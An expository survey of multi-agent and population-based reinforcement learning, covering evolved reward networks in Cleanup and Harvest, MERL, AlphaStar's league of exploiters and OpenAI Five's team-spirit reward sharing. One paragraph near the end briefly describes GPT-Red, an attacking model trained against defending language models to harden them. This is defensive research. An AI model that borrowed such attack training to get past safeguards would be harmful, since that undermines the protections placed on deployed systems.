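The soccer experiment gives better evidence on this point. Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents with random partners and copied individual agents according to match results. They added a small individual reward for running towards the ball, and early in training both teammates crowded around the ball. The weight of this reward then fell quickly as the program copied agents from winning teams. Teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance.

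Liu and colleagues also placed a player with the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate to the left or right. Early in training, the player's team completed no passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, it completed 76 and 56. The player had learned to use its teammate, at least in this situation. But the main comparison did not include a version with a fixed ball-chasing reward, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from evolving the rewards and how much from ordinary learning.

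Agents that cooperate well with one another may still be poor partners for people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested this in a shared-kitchen game based on Overcooked. Agents from population-based training did very well when paired with themselves, but with a model of human play they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. The pattern was weaker with real people. The Capture the Flag agents did better with human partners, perhaps because two players can help each other in that game without agreeing on who does what at each moment. In a test with 73 participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained with varied partners in varied kitchens coordinated with people better than agents from earlier methods.

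### Population-based training in 2025 and 2026

Most recent uses of population-based training have returned to tuning single agents. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for training robots, includes a version in which the weights and settings of the best runs replace those of the worst. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calls the technique routine outside robotics, but found only one system that used it in the robot-hand research it covered. Theory also still lags behind practice. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the original method as heuristic and models it mathematically as fast learning combined with slow selection.

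In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write that language-model developers have so far made little use of population-based training. They trained eight copies of a small language model on puzzles whose answers a program could check, and compared them with eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. Because test scores are noisy, a model copied another only after falling well behind it.

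| Average accuracy on new puzzles | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With good settings, the method mainly helped the weaker runs. The model that did best in validation scored 78.1% with population-based training and 78.0% without, so a developer who needs only one model would have gained almost nothing on these puzzles. The method rescued the whole population when the settings were poor. Xu and colleagues report larger gains on their other three benchmarks, even with tuned settings.

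*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) used a population of four "teachers" that wrote programming problems and a population of four "students" that tried to solve them. Each teacher and student was a small add-on to one shared language model. The program paired teachers with students by estimated skill. Every ten steps, it replaced the weakest quarter of each population with altered copies or mixtures of its best members. On a test of recent competition problems, the population averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for a single agent that set and solved its own problems.

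A teacher and its student don't form a team in the usual sense, because the teacher earns more when the student fails more often, unless the student never succeeds. This opposition was useful because without it, the single agent learned to set problems it could reliably solve, and its training stopped getting harder. In the two populations, students' success rates fell as teachers found harder problems and rose as students caught up.

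## Motives scored by the group, players scored by themselves

Teammates in Capture the Flag could not gain by cheating each other. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used much of the same training system on two games where players can profit at one another's expense. Each agent has a policy network that chooses its actions and a small reward network that adds a bonus to the policy's reward, depending on how the other players are doing.

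In the main version, all five players in a game shared one reward network. The program copied policies according to each player's own score and reward networks according to the whole group's score. The players learned to cooperate about as well as agents whose dislike of inequality earlier researchers had designed by hand.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games put five players on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each player sees only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it and earns a point for each apple it collects. Players can punish free riders because any player can tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

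In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows their growth. Beyond a certain level of waste, no apples grow. Each game starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples go to whoever is in the field when they appear.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Leaving the last few apples helps everyone later, but another player may take them first. Players cheat in Harvest by taking too much, rather than by contributing too little as in Cleanup.

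### How the bonus works

Each player learns from the points it earns in the game plus an internal reward, u:

Total reward = own points + u(f)

u(f) = v · max(0, Wf + b)

Here f is a list of five numbers that show how well each player has done lately, with the player's own number first. The reward network combines these numbers in two ways, using the weights W and b, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then adds the two results, weighted by v. Together, W, b and v contain 14 adjustable numbers. If they are all zero, a player learns only from its own points, while other values also reward it when its neighbours eat.

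To calculate f, the program keeps a running total of each player's points, which shrinks by 2.5% at every step:

e(t) = 0.975 e(t − 1) + r(t)

An apple therefore counts half as much after about 27 steps. Without this memory, the network would compare players at single moments, when one happens to be eating and another is not. Wang and colleagues also tried a forward-looking version, in which f held the points each player expected to earn.

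Reinforcement learning quickly adjusts a policy to increase its total reward, while the 14 numbers stay fixed. Evolution changes those numbers much more slowly, through population-based training. The program kept 50 policies and ran 500 games in parallel, drawing five players for each. Evolution began after four million steps, or 4,000 games, and the program scored each policy by a moving average over roughly the last thousand games. Each mutation raised or lowered a number by 0.1, so the numbers could change sign, unlike the rewards in Capture the Flag.

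Cleaning produces its benefits late, and mostly for other players, so an agent that learns only from its own points has trouble discovering its value. A reward network can give the agent immediate credit for the benefit to others. Evolution can find such a network because selection is based on results over many whole games.

### Private and shared motives

The table shows the results with the backward-looking version of f.

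| Who plays together | Reward network | Group total in Cleanup | Group total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random players | One per player, scored by that player's points | No better | Moderately better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better | No better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per player, scored by that player's points | Very high | Very high |
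| Random players | One shared by all five, scored by the group's points | Very high | Very high |

Without reward networks, the total fell to zero in Cleanup. In Harvest it was 400, which is what a group gets if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible.

The pot game shows why private networks mostly evolved to be selfish. Suppose a member's reward network adds half of what the others earn to its own reward. When the member contributes, it loses half a point, but the other three gain 1.5 points between them. Its network adds 0.75 for their gain, which outweighs the loss, so the member learns to contribute. But if its three teammates have selfish networks, each earns more points than it does, and selection by individual points removes the generous network.

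All four members of a group shared one network for their motives but had different policies. When the network is shared, a generous one never has to compete with a selfish one inside the same group. It spreads because groups that share it earn more.

This suggests that sharing the network mattered more than scoring it by the group. When all five players have the same network, scoring them individually or as a group should make little difference, as with the clonal robot teams. Wang and colleagues did not test private networks scored by the group's total, which would have helped separate the effect of sharing from that of group scoring. The results for mixed robot teams under team-level selection suggest that such networks would have evolved slowly, because each would have shared its score with four others.

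Policies were still copied according to the points each player earned, which should favour a player that eats while others clean. The groups cooperated anyway, presumably because each copied policy kept learning from the shared internal reward.

Matching cooperators with cooperators also worked, but only for players with reward networks. The program ranked players by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps a player had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it counted a player as cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average, which presumably also included players that were bad at finding apples. Matching ensured that players with generous reward networks played together. Without a reward network, a player still learned only from the apples it collected, and cleaning earned it none.

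The matching depends on a reliable signal of cooperation, which the simulator could supply. Biologists call this a "greenbeard" strategy, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Wang and colleagues looked for a method that worked with random partners because, as they point out, agents in such games can't normally observe a reliable signal of this kind.

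The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights was close to zero, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both final weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because players also had to respond when others took too much. Points were shared very equally in Harvest and less equally in Cleanup. The forward-looking version was less stable and generally scored lower, probably because it relied on predictions that players first had to learn.

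Wang and colleagues drew on theories of group selection but concede that their method isn't a standard case of it, because policies constantly switch between reward networks. No group of five policies stays together, and the program never copies a group as a unit. The researchers compare the shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well, regardless of how their individual members fare.

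Relatedness is another way to make agents value one another's success, and Wang and colleagues suggested studying it next. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), an agent's reward includes other agents' rewards, weighted by their genetic similarity to it. In one example, sharing three of four genes turns two players' Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which cooperating is always the better choice.

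### Seeing rewards and sharing the work

The reward networks required the exact number of points every other player had earned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this information is rarely available outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to what another agent sees and does. For example, an agent that has learned that apples are worth a point can recognise that a neighbour who gets an apple has earned a point.

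In Cleanup with five agents, these estimates worked about as well as the true rewards. They did worse in a seven-player version of Harvest, where a 50-point penalty for being hit dominated what the model learned. The agents still received everyone's observations and actions during training, so the method only relaxes the original assumption. The experimenters, rather than evolution, chose the form of the social preferences and tuned their strength.

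The results also show that scoring groups by their total can favor an unequal group over a fairer one. The most productive agents in Cleanup saw the others' true rewards and simply valued them. They collected 1,530 apples per game, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Another group, whose members used estimated rewards and disliked inequality, shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally but collected about 12% fewer apples.

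A procedure that selects by the total would choose the first group. Mohamed and colleagues also scored groups by a measure close to the geometric mean of their members' earnings, which falls towards zero if any member gets nothing. The second group did better on that measure. An engineer who wants members to share the work therefore has to include sharing in the score.

### Evolving whole teams while members practise

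Wang and colleagues used the group's score to select motives. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) used it to select whole teams, and left the members' own rewards as the designers had written them. Its method, MERL, is meant for tasks in which the team's score comes too rarely to learn from, while members' own rewards come often but can encourage behavior that doesn't help the team.

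For example, two rovers have to visit two sites. Rover 1 can reach either site but is closer to site 2, and rover 2 can reach only site 2. Each rover's own reward rises as it approaches its nearest site, so both learn to drive to site 2. The team scores best if rover 1 goes to site 1, but rovers that haven't learned to navigate will hardly ever do this by chance.

MERL runs two processes side by side.

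1. An evolutionary algorithm keeps ten teams. It scores each by the team's result and copies the best ones whole, with some splicing and mutation.
2. A separate team learns by reinforcement from its members' own rewards, using the experience of all the teams.
3. From time to time, the program copies this learning team into the population in place of the weakest team.

Members of a team share most of one network, but each has its own output layer, so they can take different roles. Copying a whole team also keeps a good combination together, as in the Pittsburgh approach. A selfish habit learned in the second process survives only if it helps a team score.

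Khadka and colleagues tested MERL on a harder version of the rover task, in which one, three or seven rovers had to reach a site together for it to count. MERL scored highest in all three cases, and the other methods' scores fell quickly once a site needed more than three rovers. Adding the two kinds of reward together in fixed proportions failed at every weighting they tried, because the rovers learned to drive to sites but not to form groups. Each method had only five runs, but the comparison counted the steps taken by all of MERL's teams, so its larger population did not give it extra practice.

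The learning team did not always help. In Keep-Away, where agents try to reach a target while an opponent pushes them away, evolution alone did slightly better than MERL, and selection discarded nearly every copy of the learning team. The team's score in that task was the sum of its members' own rewards, so a conflict between team and individual rewards can't explain the failure. The other reinforcement learning methods also struggled against this opponent.

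### Species that grow where they do well

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), the size of a group depends on its success. Agents belong to species, each with its own policy network, and play on separate islands. If a species' members earn more on one island than elsewhere, the program puts more of them there in later games. The total number of agents stays at 960, so an island can gain agents only if others lose them.

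The program never gives an island a joint score, so this isn't team-level selection, but it can still assemble useful combinations of specialists. In one game, agents eat two kinds of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. An agent earns more by sticking to one kind, and it benefits when other agents eat the other kind. Populations of four species earned more than single-species populations, both per agent and in total.

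A single species, like a clonal robot team, has to fit both jobs into one network. With several species, each can learn one job, and their numbers adjust without an engineer choosing the roles or proportions in advance.

Crowding also drove agents to explore. In another game, simulated clams could settle at once and get a modest reward, or swim to distant food. Clams that trained alone always settled too early, while clams in growing populations pushed one another outwards until some found the food.

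### Written rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents can share a motive in the form of written rules. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave six agents on a small grid the same list of rules and evolved the list to raise the group's score. The score rewarded finished building projects and survival, and penalised attacks. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so agents had a reason to sabotage one another.

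The evolved rules scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. Human-written rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules written by a language model with information about how the game worked scored 0.332. None of the three sets of rules led to much fighting, so most of the gain came from efficiency. Agents told to be helpful spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social actions. The evolved rules told agents to deliver useful materials immediately, which reduced that share to 0.9%.

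Rules evolved this way can fail when conditions change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared them with rules that agents proposed and voted on themselves. In a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.5, the evolved rules required agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who did not. The evolved rules scored 0.472 and the agents' own rules 0.376. But when the multiplier was only 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value, the evolved rules still required full contributions and did worse than having no rules. Agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapt.

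In 30 runs, the agents never voted to make members pay to punish one another, though some of their rules did include a penalty for contributing too little. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that groups are reluctant to sanction their own members.

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, evolved separate rules for two competing factions of three agents. One faction started as cooperators and the other as free riders. After 30 generations, the factions scored 0.777 and 0.782 respectively. Kumar and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the shared pot and the threat of punishment. The scoring may be a simpler explanation, because it rewarded use of the pot and penalised free riding within a faction, but did not count the points that agents kept. The faction that started as free riders could hardly have improved its score without giving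 up free riding. When the program instead rewarded that faction for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged only 0.198.

Scoring two groups separately doesn't make them rivals. In a grid game where each faction had its own projects, the second faction learned to build instead of attack, and the factions' scores were almost unrelated. Attacking became worthwhile only when a faction's fitness was its own score minus its opponent's.

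Rivalry can also affect cooperation when nothing evolves. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) had two teams of three agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One model, Phi-4, cooperated 21% of the time when agents played only for themselves and 13% when they played only against the other team. When they played both teammates and rivals, it cooperated 43% of the time, mostly with teammates. A second model showed a smaller rise, and a third did not follow the pattern. The instructions explain much of this effect because they told agents to raise their team's total, and cooperating with a teammate raises it.

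When language-model strategies spread by individual success, the results look more like those of the private reward networks. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could tell their AI assistants to act selfishly or for the collective good, and who tended to copy users with higher payoffs. In a public goods game played in random groups, only 11% of users ended up with collective assistants when the groups had 64 members, compared with 40% when they had four.

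Willis and colleagues think group selection probably helped in the small groups, because some consisted entirely of cooperators and did well. But cooperators also gave up less in small groups. The payoffs were those of the pot game, so a contributor got back half a point in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a point in a group of 64. Random changes alone would have kept collective assistants at about 50%, so selection still worked against them even in the small groups. They ended up in the majority, at 56%, only in a game about sharing a renewable resource.

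## The AlphaStar league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, in a "league" of twelve agents. The agents played one-on-one matches against each other and against old copies of each other, so no two were ever on the same side. Even so, nine of the twelve existed to find weaknesses that the other three then learned to fix. Engineers designed this division of labour; it did not arise from selection between leagues.

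### Going in circles

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against its current self. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the system, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how this can fail. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, because paper beats rock. It then learns to switch to scissors and eventually returns to rock, even though each version beats the one before.

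One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions. Suppose one past version plays rock and three play paper. Scissors does best against them, with three wins and one loss. Once enough scissors players have joined the collection, rock does best, and so on. But each new player changes the proportions less as the collection grows, and they approach one third of each, a mixture that no choice can beat on average.

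The drawback is that a strong agent wastes many games on old versions it almost always beats. StarCraft also has far more strategies than rock-paper-scissors, and an agent can't train against a strategy that none of its past versions tried.

### Three kinds of agent

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only part of the map. Players choose one of three races, each with different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. Every agent in the league started from one of these networks and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following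 a strategy taken from a human game.

The program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, which stopped learning but stayed in the league as opponents. The agents had three roles.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Current main agents, or frozen copies of them if the exploiter rarely wins | All frozen players |
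| When a frozen copy joins | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After each copy | 25% of the time after each copy |

Main exploiters look for flaws in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Neither type has to play well in general. An exploiter can specialise in a single surprise attack, and after a reset it is likely to find a different one. The main agents face the attack after a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

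### Choosing opponents by difficulty

The main agents and league exploiters pick frozen opponents by a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the chance that agent A beats player B, then

P(A plays B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all available players)

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ, which favours opponents that often beat A. A larger k concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For struggling agents and main exploiters, the program uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. The table shows how often an agent would play each of three opponents under different rules.

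| Chance that A wins | Equal chances | (1 − x)^½ | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 37% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 47% | 71% | 32% |

The rule matters most when an agent has one serious weakness. Suppose it always beats 99 players and always loses to the hundredth. Its average win rate is 99%, and if opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would face the player that beats it in only one game in a hundred. Under (1 − x)ᵏ, it plays only that opponent until it starts to win.

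The rule is still in use. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, applies it with k = ½ to a fifth of an agent's training games and uses plain self-play for the rest.

### How much the exploiters helped

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races on the game's official server, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The networks trained only by imitation had ranked above 84%. Because AlphaStar played anonymously, the test could not measure how it would do against people who had time to study it, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

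They also compared three leagues in a simpler setting with one map, one race and 10 billion steps of training.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The last column shows how well the best mixture of players from one league does against the best mixture from another. Both kinds of exploiter improved both measures. But the opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from a full league, which may have favoured main agents that had trained against similar players.

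A separate comparison, using only main agents, tested how well different ways of choosing opponents prevented forgetting. Plain self-play produced agents rated 1519, almost as strong as those trained on an equal mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents, which were rated 1540. But an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46% with self-play and 71% with the mix. Training only against past versions, each equally likely to be chosen, prevented forgetting about as well as the mix but produced agents rated only 1143.

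In the full league, the main agents rarely formed cycles with one another. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles as trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 200 among main agents alone and about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter. The larger number of exploiters in the league explains only a small part of this gap. If roughly 260 of the 900 players were main agents, about one in 40 trios with at least one exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 trios of main agents.

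### Is the league a team?

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws. This describes their effect well but not their reward, since an exploiter gains nothing when a main agent improves and starts to lose matches. It helps only because the engineers chose its opponents and put frozen copies of it among the main agents' opponents. An exploiter also cannot free ride, because it does its job by winning.

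The league doesn't select agents as population-based training does, because no agent takes on the weights of a more successful one. An exploiter that resets returns to the weights learned by imitating humans. A copy of an exploiter can join the league sooner if the exploiter wins, but a copy eventually joins even if the exploiter keeps losing.

An earlier version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind revealed in January 2019 and which had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, was closer to evolution. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) describe it as using population-based training. Its final product was also more collective, a mixture of complementary agents instead of one agent per race, but selection still acted on individual agents.

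One could object that DeepMind's engineers did select between leagues. They compared three designs, scored the main agents and the whole leagues, and used the design that came out best. On this reading, a league is a team with a joint score, and the engineers did the copying by hand.

This is partly right, but it stretches the idea of selection rather far. The engineers compared three designs once, whereas selection usually accumulates small improvements over many rounds. They had also probably settled on the full league before the comparison, since some of the test opponents came from it.

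The objection applies better to a later project that automated the choice. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved the code of an algorithm that builds a population by repeatedly adding a player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. The code determines that mixture. A language model rewrote the code, and a program scored each version by how much a player could gain by deviating from the population's final mixture, averaged over four small games. Versions with less exploitable populations were more likely to become parents of new versions.

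Here the score belongs to the whole population, and selection runs for many rounds. The recipe is copied, and the program builds a new population from it each time, much as each new Avida group grew from a single cell. The evolved algorithms did well, but parts of them were useful mainly on the games used for selection, and simplified versions did better on other games.

Selecting a league design also requires choosing whom to test it against. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several training recipes for a card game. One recipe did best against outside opponents, holding two language models to an average score of 7.3%. But its agents ranked 17.7th on average when the 20 trained agents played each other, so an engineer selecting by results inside the league would have rejected the recipe.

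### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

Exploiters need a lot of training to be useful. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt the league at Tencent with far less computing power, one race and five learning agents. The main agent kept improving, but within five days the league's strategies had too little variety. The exploiters kept restarting from the imitation network and trained for shorter periods, so they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and the gap widened as training went on.

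Han and colleagues added variety by hand, training six more imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and starting some exploiters from those. Other exploiters inherited weights instead of restarting from scratch. One type inherited from whichever earlier exploiter of the same type did best against the main agent, which brought individual-level selection back into the league. If its training periods were too short, this type filled the league with strong but similar opponents. Another type therefore inherited from an exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games, preferably close to half.

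They dropped league exploiters, suspecting that extra games against the main agent's own past versions would work as well. They did not test this directly, and their suspicion conflicts with DeepMind's comparison, though the smaller scale might explain the difference. The final system won 14 of its 15 games against three strong amateurs.

In DeepMind's league, too, the main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also from Tencent, suggests instead that exploiters that search freely may become unable to find the remaining weaknesses. The paper points out that in the games DeepMind released, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies, such as an early attack with gun turrets.

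Huang and colleagues gave exploiters explicit goals. Some exploiters started from the main agent's latest weights and tried to improve on its execution of a strategy with which it often won. Others started from the imitation network and pursued a strategy that the main agent executed poorly. When these exploiters were rewarded for overall similarity to the target strategy, they tended to build its common units and skip the crucial ones, so Huang and colleagues introduced a reward that counted correct units only up to the first mistake.

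Huang and colleagues also trained agents to predict what the opponent was doing and rewarded them for scouting. After ten days, they compared the resulting league with their own copy of AlphaStar's league, which they had trained with the same computing power.

| | Copy of AlphaStar | New league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
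| Score of the whole league against the other | 22% | 78% |

The average win rates don't show most of the difference in robustness. The table doesn't separate the effect of the exploiters' goals from the effects of prediction and scouting, but in a shorter test, exploiters with chosen goals helped more than exploiters with random ones. After the agent had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played it 20 times and looked for weaknesses. The agent led at first, then lost ground as they learned, and finished with two 10–10 ties and a 12–8 win.

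Engineers can also supply varied opponents directly. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of an agent's opponents are past versions of itself, and the rest come from a fixed pool of 20. Four in that pool race for the fastest lap and ignore the other racers.

### Leagues for language models

Developers of language models have so far borrowed parts of the league. Castanyer and colleagues, for example, paired the teachers and students they trained using a version of AlphaStar's sampling rule that favours even matches.

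The closest thing to an exploiter is the attacking model in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it to attack a varied population of defending models that were learning at the same time, then used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust. As in AlphaStar, the attacker is rewarded for succeeding, and the defenders improve because they have to face it.

Other projects use past versions as opponents. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) trains a model against up to three of its predecessors at once, and the "team" in its title refers to these opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors. Showing the model mainly the newest and best opponent seemed to produce programs that beat that opponent but were brittle against others, while showing it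 five opponents encouraged more general play. In *MARSHAL* (2025), models trained against fixed expert opponents had a similar problem, doing much worse on unfamiliar games than models trained by self-play.

The case for concentrating on the hardest opponents is less clear for language models. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) had a pool of eight models compete on mathematics problems and tried four ways of choosing opponents. Moving gradually towards harder opponents gave the best score of the four, 0.878, while favouring the hardest throughout gave the worst, 0.861. Training without opponents gave 0.857. These differences are small, but they fit AlphaStar's practice of giving struggling agents evenly matched games.

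## Team rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from OpenAI Five on

AlphaStar's agents always played alone, but OpenAI Five, trained at about the same time to play Dota 2, was a team of five agents. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much each agent's reward should depend on its teammates' rewards. It set this with a weight called "team spirit", which started low and rose during training. Sharing rewards removes the gain from cheating, but it also makes it harder to determine what each agent's own actions achieved. Much of the research on cooperative reinforcement learning tries to address this difficulty.

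### Team spirit

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained one neural network to play all five heroes. The team was clonal, because copies of the network with the same weights controlled every hero. Each copy also received an input that identified its hero. In April 2019 the team beat the world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

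A hero takes about 20,000 steps in a game, so the final result gives it little guidance. The designers therefore added rewards for things that good players try to do. Some went in full to every hero on the team, such as the reward for destroying a tower. Others went only to the hero concerned, such as the reward for gaining gold and the penalty for dying. Team spirit, t, then mixed each hero's reward with the team's average:

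Hero's final reward = (1 − t) · own reward + t · team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing. With t at 0, the hero keeps all 10. With t at 0.5, it gets 6 and each teammate gets 1. With t at 1, each of the five heroes gets 2. The team's total is 10 in all three cases.

Evolution determined how much players valued one another's points in the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, but OpenAI's engineers set this weight, t, by hand. They wanted it to end at 1 because the goal was for the team to win, but they started it lower to give each hero a less noisy training signal while it was still learning to fight.

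OpenAI's accounts of the team spirit schedule differ. In a blog post, OpenAI (2018) wrote that team spirit rose from 0 to 1, while Berner and colleagues report a rise from 0.3 to 1. Both may be right, because the post describes the system as of June 6, 2018, and the training run in the paper began on June 30. In a second run, which used the final settings from the start, team spirit rose only from 0.3 to 0.8. By then the agents were winning over 98% of their games against the original OpenAI Five, evidently without needing full sharing, so OpenAI stopped the run before the planned increase to 1.

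Berner and colleagues measured the effect of team spirit only early in training, in smaller runs. They used a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted player about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. Agents with a team spirit of 0 were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, but those with 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to work best later in training but did not test this. They also could not repeat every experiment.

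The second run also had trouble with Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by any player. Agents got worse when they began to use it, although the original run, which introduced the item only after team spirit reached 1, had coped with it. Berner and colleagues suspect that rewards became too variable when such a valuable item could change hands. This would fit the difference between the runs, since under full sharing a hero's reward depends much less on which teammate ends up with the item.

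### How much sharing makes contributing pay

The public goods game shows what such a mixture does to cheating. With N members and a multiplier of m, a contributor gives up 1 point and gets back m/N. The team's total rises by m − 1, so its average rises by (m − 1)/N. With team spirit t, a contributor's reward therefore changes by

(1 − t)(m/N − 1) + t(m − 1)/N

This is positive, so contributing pays, when

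m > N − t(N − 1)

In a team of five, the multiplier has to exceed 5 without sharing, 3 when t is 0.5, and 1 under full sharing. Large teams need much more sharing. With a multiplier of 2, t has to exceed two thirds in a team of four and 0.99 in a team of 100.

Agents that share weights, like OpenAI's five heroes, can still need to share rewards. Clonal robot teams cooperated even when the algorithm selected individual robots, because evolution compares a whole team of contributors with a whole team of cheats. But reinforcement learning usually makes an action more likely if it raised the reward of the member that took it, while the others carried on as before. In the doubling game with four members and no reward sharing, each copy of the network would learn that it loses half a point by contributing, and the whole team would end up keeping its points.

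Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues (2020), in *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons*, derived the same threshold for players that evolve. Their model pools part of the players' payoffs and divides it equally. A gene sets each player's probability of contributing. They simulated groups of five with multipliers from 3 to 6 and eleven levels of pooling, running 100 populations for 100,000 generations in each case. Without pooling, cooperation evolved only when the multiplier was above about 5, and this threshold fell as pooling increased, as the formula predicts.

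Hintze and colleagues conclude that players cooperate fully once more than half of the payoff is pooled. This threshold holds only because the lowest pot multiplier they tested was 3. With a multiplier of 2, five players would have to pool more than three quarters of the payoff. The method is a mild form of group-level selection, since it still copies individuals and only makes groupmates' chances of being copied more equal.

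### What full sharing costs

Full reward sharing can make it hard to separate a member's effect from those of its teammates. If a hero does something useful just as a teammate blunders, the hero's reward falls and training discourages the useful action. Sunehag and colleagues call these misleading signals "spurious rewards", and they become more common as teams grow.

With full sharing among N members, a member needs roughly N times as much experience to detect the effect of its own action. This estimate assumes that the members' points vary at random, independently and by the same amount, and that an action affects only the points of the member that takes it. Sharing then divides the action's effect by N, but divides the random variation only by √N. The table gives the results for a team of five.

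| Team spirit | Contributing pays if the multiplier exceeds | Experience needed, compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.02 times |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1 | 5 times |

The drawback of sharing rewards stays small until sharing is nearly complete, which may partly explain why intermediate values worked well for OpenAI. Heroes' rewards in the actual game are not independent, though, so the numbers are only a guide.

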